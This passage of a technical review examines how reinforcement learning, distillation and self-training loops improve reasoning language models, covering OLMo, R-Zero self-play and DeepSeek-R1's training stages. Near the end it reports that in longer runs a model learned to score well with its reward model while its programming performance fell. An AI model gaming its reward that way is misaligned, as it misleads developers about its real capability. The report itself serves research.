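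Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these accounts on two of the saved copies of OLMo 2 that its developers released. One was from the end of pre-training and the other from just after the start of mid-training, an extra round of training on selected, task-focused text. The researchers used newly generated arithmetic problems, so leaked answers could not explain a gain. Each copy wrote a set of attempts, and every attempt received a random reward. The researchers then trained both copies on each set, running each combination of copy and set 16 times.

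| Who wrote the attempts | Copy trained on them | Score before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training copy | Pre-training copy | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pre-training copy | Mid-training copy | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training copy | Pre-training copy | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training copy | Mid-training copy | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

Within each set, both copies learned from the same text and rewards, yet the mid-training copy gained several times as much. The quality of the attempts can't explain that difference, so it must come from what the learner already knew. The best scores are much less informative than the averages. One of 16 runs reached 80%, but the average gain was 4.5 points, so that run's score was largely luck.

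Reinforcement learning can improve a model even when the questions are meaningless. Mao and colleagues replaced each problem with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In the best run, a model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, its score never rose above 23%. The prompt apparently triggered a way of working that the model already had, and some of the random updates strengthened it.

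The gains from RL with correct rewards also depended on earlier training. Two copies of OLMo 2 both scored 3.5% before RL. After the same RL, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Most of the difference comes from the text each copy was trained on before RL, which people had chosen. Comparing only the scores before and after RL would attribute the whole gain to RL in both cases.

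### Models whose pre-training is fully known

Nobody outside a company can check whether its base model was already trained on a given kind of problem. Some researchers avoid this by training small models from scratch on text they generate themselves.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. A program generates each problem from a diagram of quantities and the links between them, so the researchers know every correct step. A typical problem is to find the number of animals in a zoo, and its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it. The researchers count an attempt as correct only if both the steps and the answer are right, which rules out lucky guesses.

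Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then ran RL on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges (7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations) and measured pass@128.

On problems within the pre-training range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. This matches what Yue and colleagues saw on standard tests. On harder problems, RL on the 11–14 range consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42 points. Before RL, the model could sometimes solve problems in that range but usually failed. Training on much harder problems gave it too few successes to learn from, and training on problems it had already mastered left no room to improve.

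Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that the two sides of the dispute were measuring different cases. RL selects among abilities the model already has when pre-training has covered the skills needed, and it adds ability when pre-training has left room to improve and the problems are at the limit of what the model can do. As that limit moves, a developer can choose new problems to match.

A second experiment tested how much pre-training a model needs in a new setting before RL can teach it harder problems there. The researchers pre-trained models on zoo problems of every difficulty and a small number of very simple problems set in a school, then ran RL on both settings. If school problems made up 0.1% of the pre-training text or less, RL did not carry the model's skill over to harder school problems. With 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations.

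The study also divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training on worked solutions and RL on the model's own attempts, both using problems with 11 to 14 operations. One RL problem, with six attempts of up to 2,048 tokens, takes about as much compute as 20,480 tokens of ordinary training. A mixture of the two methods beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Mostly mid-training with a little RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while harder problems benefited from a larger share of RL.

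In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that what RL adds also depends on the type of reasoning. They pre-trained a similar small model on short, simple stories about people and objects, then ran RL with 15 different sets of problems. RL raised pass@1 and pass@128 together when the model had to track events forward, recover a missing event or infer a rule. On analogies it raised pass@1 much more than pass@128, which looks like selection. Outside the range of the RL problems, training made the model worse on average at recovering missing events, while the other skills kept 50–70% of their gains.

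Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, separated the two effects within one experiment. Because their starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already knew ordinary arithmetic, they replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols and had it calculate modulo 11. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting value. A model can work forward through the steps, which suits the first type, or backward from the end, which suits the second.

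The researchers used SFT to teach one group of models only forward reasoning, another only backward reasoning, and a third both, with the direction picked at random for each problem. All three groups scored about 80% on problems with two to five steps. The researchers then trained the models with RL on problems with six to nine steps.

| Taught by SFT | Score after RL |
|---|---|
| Forward reasoning only | about 60% |
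| Backward reasoning only | about 50% |
| Both | at least 95% |

The models that knew both methods improved mostly by learning to match the method to the problem. They also got somewhat better at carrying out each method, as long as the RL problems were harder than the ones in SFT. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method appear during RL. The 35-point difference between the first and last rows therefore came from 2,048 examples written before RL began, but the model needed its own attempts to learn which method to use on which problem.

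These experiments all used small models and artificial problems. They show when RL teaches a model new skills and when it only strengthens skills the model already has. Which of these happens in a leading model on a given problem depends on what its pre-training text contained, and companies don't publish that.

### RL against SFT on the same problems

If RL adds something by having a model learn from its own attempts, it should beat SFT on the same problems. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on abductive reasoning, which means finding the explanation that best fits some evidence. The researchers trained two models on 2,400 problems. SFT used one synthetic explanation per problem, while RL rewarded the model's own attempts when the final answer was right. The table shows the average change in score, in percentage points, on 11 kinds of task not used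 in training.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −0.41 | −0.42 |
| RL, rewarding correct answers | +5.91 | +3.77 |
| RL, also rewarding good use of evidence | +8.15 | +7.31 |
| RL, rewarding correct answers, on general reasoning problems | −0.80 | −1.73 |

RL beat SFT on average on both models, but the gains were uneven across tasks. On murder mysteries, RL with correct-answer rewards raised the DeepSeek model's score by 30 points, which is 72% of its total gain across the 11 tasks. Without that task, its average gain falls from 3.8 points to 1.1. Qwen3-4B's gain is spread more widely across tasks and falls from 5.9 to 4.4.

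In the last row, the same learning rule gave no gain with a similar number of general reasoning problems, so the choice of problems made a difference of 5.5 to 6.7 points. The model wrote its own attempts in both cases.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. It tested the popular slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", which Chu and colleagues introduced in 2025. Ren, Wang and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had stopped SFT too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems, using only long traces with correct answers from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, maths scores had risen but scores in other subjects had improved little or fallen. With more passes, most of those scores recovered and ended above the starting point.

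Repetition mattered even when the total amount of training was the same. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, while a single pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. The next table shows the results of eight passes through different training sets of about 20,000 examples.

| Training text | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
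| Long traces from Qwen3-32B | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| The same solutions without the traces | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Human-written solutions to the same problems | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 |
| Long traces for Countdown, a number game | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

Human-written solutions made the model worse on all three tests. This is one of the few direct comparisons between human and machine text on the same problems, but the human solutions were short, of mixed quality and often missing steps, so the result is weak evidence about careful human reasoning written out in full. More surprisingly, traces from Countdown, a game that involves only combining numbers to reach a target, improved science and programming scores. Ren and colleagues think the model learned habits such as checking and backtracking, and that it needed enough prior knowledge to use them. A weaker base model, InternLM2.5-20B, gained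 much less from Countdown, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing even from the maths traces.

They then compared SFT with GRPO from the same 14-billion-parameter base model, using the same problems and the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They did not match total compute and warn that GRPO is sensitive to reward design, so the result doesn't show that SFT is better in general.

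The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Ren and colleagues had about eight times as many problems, a larger model, a strong teacher and long traces with checked answers. The SFT in *CEDAR-GRPO* may also have suffered from poor explanations or too little training. Together, the studies still show that RL's advantage over SFT depends on the text used for SFT. A model can learn more from a stronger model's good traces than from its own attempts, but training on a small set of synthetic explanations can make it worse.

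### Changing the learning rule

Yue and colleagues reimplemented six published variants of RL's learning rule, including GRPO and the older PPO, and used each to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 2,000 problems. The RL models' pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256 by between 42.6 points (RLOO) and 43.9 points (GRPO), so the choice of rule changed the gap by at most 1.3 points.

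Changing which attempts the model learns from can matter more. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) calculated the GRPO advantages as usual, then discarded either the correct or the incorrect attempts before updating the model. They used two models that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. The scores are averages over four tests outside the training domain.

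| Attempts used for the update | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 41.3 | 59.8 |
| Correct and incorrect | 44.9 | 64.7 |
| Incorrect only | 46.1 | 64.7 |
| Correct only | 44.1 | 61.3 |

Training a model only to avoid its failed attempts worked as well as ordinary RL on these tests. On the training domain, learning from both successful and failed attempts was generally better for the smaller model. Failed attempts are also the model's own output, but self-distillation normally discards them.

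A model learns nothing from much of the text it writes during RL. Mu and colleagues had a model attempt each problem in two widely used training sets eight times. Only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other produced a mixture of right and wrong answers, and the rest gave GRPO no signal. They replaced some failed attempts at very hard problems with correct solutions from elsewhere, but the model still had difficulty learning from those problems.

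Rewards that people designed more carefully brought larger gains than new update rules did. *CEDAR-GRPO* used a separate model to score how well each attempt used the evidence, which added 2.2 points for one of the trained models and 3.5 for the other. Zhang, Neubig and Yue rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, this raised pass@1 from 5.6% to 9.9% and pass@128 from 23.2% to 27.7%. These studies used different models and tests, so their gains can't be compared precisely with the 1.3 points from changing the update rule.

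Yue and colleagues quadrupled the self-generated text at each update by raising the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the RL model when both had enough tries. They left open whether a much larger RL run would change that.

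## Experiments in which a model trains repeatedly on its own output

To observe the trace loop directly, researchers have to train a model on its own output, have the improved model write the next batch, and record a score after every round. A single RL run or round of SFT can't show whether a better model writes better training text. Several groups have published round-by-round scores since 2025, nearly all for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

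### Sample, check, filter, train, repeat

The best-known early version is STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. Later versions share its basic steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to each problem in a training set.
2. A program compares each final answer with an answer key.
3. The program discards solutions with wrong answers, and often limits how many it keeps per problem.
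4. The researchers use SFT to train the model on the remaining solutions.
5. The new model goes back to step 1.

STaR also drew training text from problems the model had failed, by giving it the correct answer and having it write reasoning that led there. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that STaR then fine-tuned the base model again instead of continuing to train the improved model.

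Costello and colleagues dropped the hints and continued training from the improved model each round. They used two of Google's Gemma 2 models and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In each round, the model wrote ten solutions per problem, and the researchers trained it on 2,000 correct ones, at most one per problem. They discarded the previous round's solutions, so a growing dataset could not explain the gains. The problems and answer key stayed the same throughout. The table gives scores on 500 test questions, with one attempt and with 20 (pass@20).

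| Round | Gemma 2 2B, one attempt | Gemma 2 2B, pass@20 | Gemma 2 9B, one attempt | Gemma 2 9B, pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 41.9 | 76.0 | 66.4 | 88.4 |
| 1 | 52.5 | 83.0 | 81.1 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 83.0 | 82.3 | 89.4 |
| 3 | 56.9 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 90.2 |
| 4 | 57.6 | 83.2 | not run | not run |

The first round produced two-thirds of the smaller model's total gain and 92% of the larger one's. Pass@20 barely changed after that, so the later rounds made the models more reliable without widening the range of problems they could solve. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in RL.

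Some of the gain could come from extra training, regardless of which model wrote the traces. Costello and colleagues also trained the smaller model in a single round on 6,000 of the original model's solutions, and it scored 51.6%. When it trained on the same number of examples over three rounds, with 2,000 fresh solutions in each, it scored 56.9%. The 5.3-point difference is the closest these experiments come to a direct measure of the trace loop, and it is about a third of the 15.0 points the model had gained by round three. But the best single-round model, trained on 4,000 examples, scored 54.8%, which is 2.1 points below the three-round model.

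The same experiments compare the model's own traces with human ones, a comparison the teacher-trace experiments did not include. Each row below shows one round of training the smaller model on 2,000 examples.

| Training text | One attempt | Pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 76.0 |
| Human-written solutions | 45.5 | 83.0 |
| Its own solutions, unchecked | 45.1 | 71.6 |
| Its own solutions, correct ones only | 52.5 | 83.0 |
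| Solutions from the 9B model | 54.0 | 83.8 |

Training on the model's own correct solutions scored 7 points higher than training on human solutions when the model had one attempt per problem, but the two tied on pass@20. An answer counted only if it matched the key exactly, including its format, so some of that lead may come from formatting. Checking the solutions accounted for 7.4 of the 10.6 points gained in the first round. Guha and colleagues found no such benefit from checking when the traces came from a stronger teacher.

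On CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, the loop produced smaller gains. The larger model rose from 5.1% to 7.9% in three rounds, again with most of the gain in the first round. The smaller model rose from 0.90% to 1.14% in four rounds.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, ran four rounds with a far larger set of 747,000 maths problems. The model searched through many possible solution steps, and a second small model scored them. The researchers retrained both models in each round. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH test rose from 58.8% to 90.0%. The final score includes the use of search during the test, so the 31-point gain combines the effects of repeated training and search.

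### The round ratio

The round ratio is the gain from one round of self-training divided by the gain from the round before. If the first gain is *g* and the ratio *r* stays constant and below 1, the gains form a series with a finite sum:

total gain = *g* + *rg* + *r*²*g* + … = *g* / (1 − *r*)

If the first round gains 10 points and each later round gains half as much as the one before (a ratio of 0.5), the total gain cannot exceed 20 points, however many rounds follow. At a ratio of 1, every round adds as much as the first. Growth models of AI progress use a related number, the loop term, which has the same threshold of 1. *Lossy self-improvement*, an Interconnects essay about the wider research loop, says runaway progress requires, among other things, that each new model bring a bigger improvement than the last, which means a ratio above 1. The essay predicts that friction will prevent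 this.

The smaller Gemma model gained 10.6, 3.5, 0.9 and 0.7 points over four rounds, so the ratios of each gain to the previous one were 0.33, 0.26 and 0.78. The last ratio is mostly noise because it compares two gains of less than a point on a 500-question test. If each gain were 0.33 times the previous one, the total gain would be 10.6 / (1 − 0.33) = 15.8 points, for a final score of 57.7%. The model had reached 57.6% by round four. For the larger model, both ratios are about 0.08, and the same calculation gives a final score of 82.4%, which equals its score after round three.

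Benchmark points can make a healthy loop look as if it is dying. Suppose a model goes from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%. The gains are 5 and 2.5 points, a ratio of 0.5, although each round removed half of the remaining errors. The S-shaped curve that Ho and Berg fitted converts scores to compute:

log compute-equivalent gain = (1/*a*) × [ln(*s*₂ / (1 − *s*₂)) − ln(*s*₁ / (1 − *s*₁))]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores before and after a round, and *a* is the steepness of the curve. The two gains become 0.75/*a* and 0.72/*a*, so their ratio is 0.96 whatever the value of *a*.

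The conversion barely changes the Gemma results, so the scale does not explain the shrinking gains. The larger model's first ratio rises from 0.08 to 0.10, and the smaller model's ratios stay the same because its scores lie near 50%, where the curve is almost straight.

### Loops that invent their own problems

The loops described so far need people to supply the problems, and Costello and colleagues also needed an answer key. Two systems from 2025 aimed to do without either. In *Absolute Zero*, a single model writes small coding tasks and solves them, and the researchers run the code to check the answers. A task may be to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The model's reward for writing a task is higher the less often it solves that task, but zero if it never does.

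*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to maths problems, which no program can check without an answer key. It starts with two copies of a base model, the Challenger and the Solver. The Challenger writes a question, and the Solver answers it several times. The most common answer becomes the label, and *s* is the share of answers that match it. The Challenger's reward is the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s*, minus a penalty for repetitive wording, so the reward before the penalty is highest when half the answers match the label. The Solver then trains with GRPO on the questions with a middling *s*, using these labels, and the cycle repeats.

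Two successors to R-Zero address its weaknesses. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) penalises questions that resemble those of earlier rounds. R-Quest, introduced in *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), trains the Solver to reject faulty questions and uses a frozen copy of the base model to spot repeated ones. Both groups started from Qwen3-4B-Base and averaged scores on the same seven maths tests.

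| System | Rounds | Score in Li, He and colleagues | Score in Li, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| Absolute Zero | one final score | 46.4 | not tested |
| R-Zero | 3 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| R-Zero | 10 | not tested | 34.6 |
| R-Diverse | 3 | 50.7 | not given |
| R-Diverse | 5 (right column: best of 5) | 52.6 | 49.8 |
| R-Quest | best of 5 | not tested | 51.6 |
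| R-Quest | 10 | not tested | 51.9 |

R-Zero peaked at round three, and by round ten it scored more than 11 points below the model it started from. R-Quest avoided that collapse but also levelled off, with its best score rising by only 0.3 points between rounds five and ten.

The two groups agree on R-Zero's score after three rounds but not on the base model's, so they measure gains of 6.5 and 2.9 points. On MATH-500, the base model scored 68.2% in one paper and 74.2% in the other. Untrained models often give answers in forms that a grading program can't read, and the groups may have handled such answers differently. More than half of R-Zero's published gain depends on which group's base score is used.

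Uncertainty about the base model's score also affects the estimate of how quickly the gains shrink. R-Diverse gained 8.1 points in its first three rounds and 1.9 in the next two, which fits a pattern where each round gains about 0.67 times as much as the one before and the score levels off near 54. If the base model's true score was 46.2, the first three rounds added only 4.5 points, the ratio is about 0.84, and the score would level off near 57. The gains would then be shrinking more slowly than they appear to from the reported scores.

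Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on the same base model. Accuracy on the MATH test peaked at round four, and the real decline began at round nine. A formula for the sum of shrinking gains can't describe a run like this, because the later gains are negative.

### Why the gains turn into losses

R-Zero's reward can be equally high for a hard question and a flawed one. If the Solver answers a question ten times and six answers agree, the Challenger gets a reward of 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5. The question may be difficult but fair, or it may leave out a condition that the Solver fills in differently on different attempts.

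Li, Huang and colleagues used a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to check 200 R-Zero questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Among the questions R-Zero kept for training, the share was 27.6%, so the filter made the problem worse. Contradictory conditions, missing solutions and ambiguity accounted for 80% of the faults in a larger set.

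To test whether bad questions caused the decline, the researchers trained the base model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and separately on the same set after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired those 507. The base model's score rose from 46.2 to only 46.5 with the original set, but to 49.9 with the repaired set.

Majority voting is a poor way to label questions when most attempts are wrong. By round ten, the most common answer was correct for only 2.1% of R-Zero's valid questions. About half of its questions were valid, so roughly 1% of the Challenger's questions were both valid and correctly labelled. The figure for R-Quest was just over 50%. These counts treat missing and unresolved answers as wrong, so they somewhat understate accuracy. It is still surprising that R-Quest held its gains with nearly half of its labels wrong.

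The five most common types of problem made up 17% of R-Zero's training questions in round one and 69% in round five. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares the wording of questions, and it split the largest type into 22 groups. Li, He and colleagues point out that the penalty also compares questions only within the current batch, so the Challenger, the model that writes the questions, can repeat ones from earlier rounds. Their method translates each question into a short program before comparing, so that a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as the same as one about cars and wheels.

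Longer questions can also make a model's output look more varied. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, tracked the variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions. This measure fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps and then recovered, mainly because the questions had become much longer.

Faulty questions seem to do more damage than repeated ones. When Li, Huang and colleagues removed R-Quest's validity check, scores collapsed in the late rounds. Removing the repetition check lowered scores only mildly, and they stayed above the base model's. Stricter control of repetition also lowered scores, perhaps because it rejected harder versions of familiar problems.

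Wang and colleagues combine these failures into one measurement. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then test how well it predicts the next round's:

*C*ₜ = average loss on round *t* − average loss on round *t* − 1

If *C*ₜ is near zero, the new round contains almost nothing new compared with the last one. In the 15-round run, it reached zero at round three, one round before accuracy peaked. *C*ₜ measures novelty but not correctness, so a round full of new but badly posed questions could still score well.

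### Where people come in

Huang and colleagues say that R-Zero works "without any pre-existing tasks and labels". This is true in the narrow sense that nobody gives it a list of problems or an answer key.

But R-Zero fits the view of Li, Zhao and colleagues that human curation moves elsewhere rather than disappearing. People chose the reward that peaks when answers split evenly, the range of agreement a question must fall within, and the penalty for repetition. They also wrote the Challenger's prompt, which asks for problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The least visible human input is the decision about when to stop. R-Zero's published result comes from round three of a loop that later collapses, and Li, Huang and colleagues report each method's best round as measured by benchmarks with answer keys. Without those benchmarks, or a substitute such as *C*ₜ,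 nobody would know that round three was better than round ten.

R-Quest lasted longer because it received more outside help. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 1,943 training questions as valid or invalid and supplied answers to the valid ones, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. Those examples made up 10% of the Solver's training data in every later round. The system needs no further calls to a stronger model, but by the definition used here, its gains come partly from a teacher.

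Yu and colleagues measured what human data adds to self-play by mixing some into R-Zero. They took it from WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers that other researchers had gathered from the web. They averaged scores over nine tests of maths and general reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human data | 48.2 | 53.7 |
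| With 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| With 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct, no self-play | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Self-play alone achieved 51% of the gain from the full human dataset on the smaller model and 62% on the larger one. Adding about 2,300 human examples then raised scores by 1.7 and 1.4 points, respectively. On the larger model, 5% of the data plus self-play slightly beat all of the data without it. Human examples and self-play can therefore partly replace each other, and a small number of human examples helps considerably. Low starting scores may inflate the contribution of self-play here too. The 4B model starts at 72.6% on GSM8K in this study but at 88.6% in Li, Huang and colleagues' measurements.

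Absolute Zero is harder to reconcile with the view that human input only moves elsewhere and doesn't shrink. People wrote the Python interpreter it uses, but only once, and the interpreter is as accurate in round 100 as in round one. R-Zero's majority vote becomes less accurate as the loop runs, so people have to intervene again or stop the loop. An interpreter or a proof checker needs no new human work in each round, which is what matters for forecasts. But it covers only tasks that a program can check, and it doesn't prevent repetition. Yu and colleagues list Absolute Zero among the methods that often level off early.

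### From small models to frontier ones

Larger models may gain more from each round. Costello and colleagues ran one round on four models of different sizes. The last column gives the gain in log units from the formula above, before dividing by *a*.

| Model | Before | After one round | Gain in points | Gain in log units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 18.2 | 20.8 | 2.6 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.9 | 52.5 | 10.6 | 0.43 |
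| Gemma 2 9B | 66.4 | 81.1 | 14.7 | 0.78 |
| Llama 70B | 78.6 | 91.5 | 12.9 | 1.08 |

The 9B model gained the most in points, but the gain in log units rises steadily with model size. This trend is only suggestive, because the 70B model trained on 6,000 examples rather than 2,000 and the models come from two families. The larger Gemma model stopped improving sooner than the smaller one. Both had only school maths to practise on, and the larger model could already solve most of it.

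These ratios may not apply to a leading model, partly because its developer can keep adding harder problems, while Costello and colleagues deliberately reused the same ones in every round. The scale of training also differs. With Li, Huang and colleagues' settings, the Solver trains on about 38,000 attempts per round, or 384,000 over ten rounds, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 5.3 million.

A stronger model may also be a better judge of its own questions. In R-Quest, the Solver's accuracy at telling valid questions from invalid ones rose from 65% to 73% over ten rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. If that ability grows with general capability, a frontier model could train on its own output for longer before its labels become too unreliable.

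Other differences make the small experiments look too favourable. A small model has plenty of room to improve on skills that are common in its pre-training text, and researchers can use a stronger model to check its work, as R-Quest did. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use. Its successive models also differ in pre-training, problems and methods, not only in traces, as in industrial-scale self-distillation. Dividing one generation's gain by the previous generation's would therefore give a ratio that reflects all of these changes, and the ratio for the trace loop alone could be higher or lower.

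## Training recipes that developers have published

A few developers have published detailed accounts of how they trained a large reasoning model. These runs are closer to what leading companies do than the small self-training loops are, but the developers wanted a good model and made few clean comparisons. When looking for evidence in their reports, it helps to ask who wrote the traces, what people supplied, how much compute the training took, and what the developers removed to test its effect.

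### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek ran RL directly on its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, because it suspected that human examples would limit the strategies the model tried. The resulting model, R1-Zero, therefore wrote every reasoning trace it learned from. According to the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

The size of the gain depends on which model R1-Zero is compared with. DeepSeek-V3, the same base model after ordinary post-training, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero scored 62.3 points higher than the raw base model, but 38.7 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, the assistant that DeepSeek already had.

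People supplied the problems and the means of checking them. DeepSeek lists 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes from GitHub, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, some of them machine-made. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The list may be incomplete, since it totals 88,000 problems, while DeepSeek's description of 10,400 updates of 32 problems each as 1.6 passes through the data implies about 208,000.

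DeepSeek also changed the settings during the run, doubling the maximum trace length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates. Both the length of the model's traces and its score then jumped. The word "wait", which DeepSeek counts as a sign that the model is rethinking, was nearly absent early in training and spiked after about 8,000 updates. The model wrote the longer traces itself, but only after DeepSeek had raised the limit and provided the extra compute.

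The gain also depended on the base model. DeepSeek first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their traces grew longer. RL worked on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. Size wasn't the only factor, since Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after RL, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. Alibaba released that model before OpenAI released o1, so its training text could hardly have included traces from reasoning models. This is less certain for DeepSeek-V3-Base, because DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI's models among the web pages it had collected.

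DeepSeek tried a method much closer to AlphaZero and gave it up. One model searched through partial solutions, guided by a second model that estimated how promising each one was. DeepSeek then trained both models on the results and repeated the process. A text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess game, and the second model was too hard to train for the loop to keep improving. Gwern cited AlphaZero as the precedent for the trace loop, but DeepSeek succeeded with plain sampling and a check on the final answer.

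### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek built R1 in four more stages, mainly to make a better product.

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand edited traces. R1-Zero wrote them, and DeepSeek kept those that were readable and had correct answers. Annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.
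2. The fine-tuned model went through RL.
3. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were correct attempts by the model from stage 2. The rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions.
4. The new model went through 1,700 more RL updates, and the last 400 included rewards based on human preferences.

The table gives scores after each stage. On ArenaHard, a GPT-4 model judges answers to open-ended questions.

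| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1,444 | 53.6 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1,534 | 77.0 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1,687 | 73.2 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1,746 | 75.6 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2,029 | 92.3 |

The four stages raised the AIME score by only 1.9 points and lowered the GPQA Diamond score by 4.3, but they helped a great deal with contest programming and open-ended questions. Human editing and preference ratings therefore had little to do with R1's maths scores, though they probably explain much of its advantage as an assistant. R1-Zero is an imperfect test of what the edited traces contributed, because it had far more RL. Its training took about 101,000 GPU-hours, compared with 41,000 for the later training of R1.

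Stages 1 and 3 show that training on stored traces can pass on an ability with little compute. In stage 1, training on a few thousand edited traces raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero made in 10,400 RL updates. In stage 3, DeepSeek discarded the stage 2 weights and started again from the base model. SFT alone brought the new model to 78.1%, slightly above the 74.0% of the model that wrote most of the traces. The 4.1-point difference is little more than one AIME problem, and may come from keeping only correct attempts or from the other 200,000 examples.

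DeepSeek counts 147,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and R1 together, of which creating the SFT data took about 5,000, or 3%. At $2 an hour, the total comes to $294,000. This excludes pre-training, which costs far more for most models, and the earlier experiments on smaller models.

Some rewards that developers chose lowered performance on other tasks. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, and a test on a 7-billion-parameter model linked that reward to slightly worse coding. The company also limited preference rewards to a short phase at the end of training, because in longer runs the model learned to score well with the reward model while its Codeforces performance fell.

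DeepSeek's researchers published the recipe in *Nature* in September 2025, as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

### Distillation into smaller models

DeepSeek reused the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, without any RL. To find out whether RL could have done as well, it also trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with RL for more than 10,000 updates on maths, code and science problems.

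| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on its own attempts | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on the R1 data | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Training on the teacher's traces gave better results on every test, including a 25.6-point lead on AIME. The RL model, making 512 attempts per update, had generated more than 5 million traces, over six times the number in the R1 data. This suggests that a model with a much stronger teacher should learn from the teacher's traces.

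*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also reports that distillation outperformed RL, with only a small number of examples. The distilled model used many more logical connectives and human-sounding phrases than the RL model. It also more often tried several approaches and monitored its own progress, and the researchers think these two behaviors explain much of its advantage.

The small models' gains depended on the GPU-hours DeepSeek had already used to train R1. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical but that advancing beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger RL runs.

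### MAI-Thinking-1

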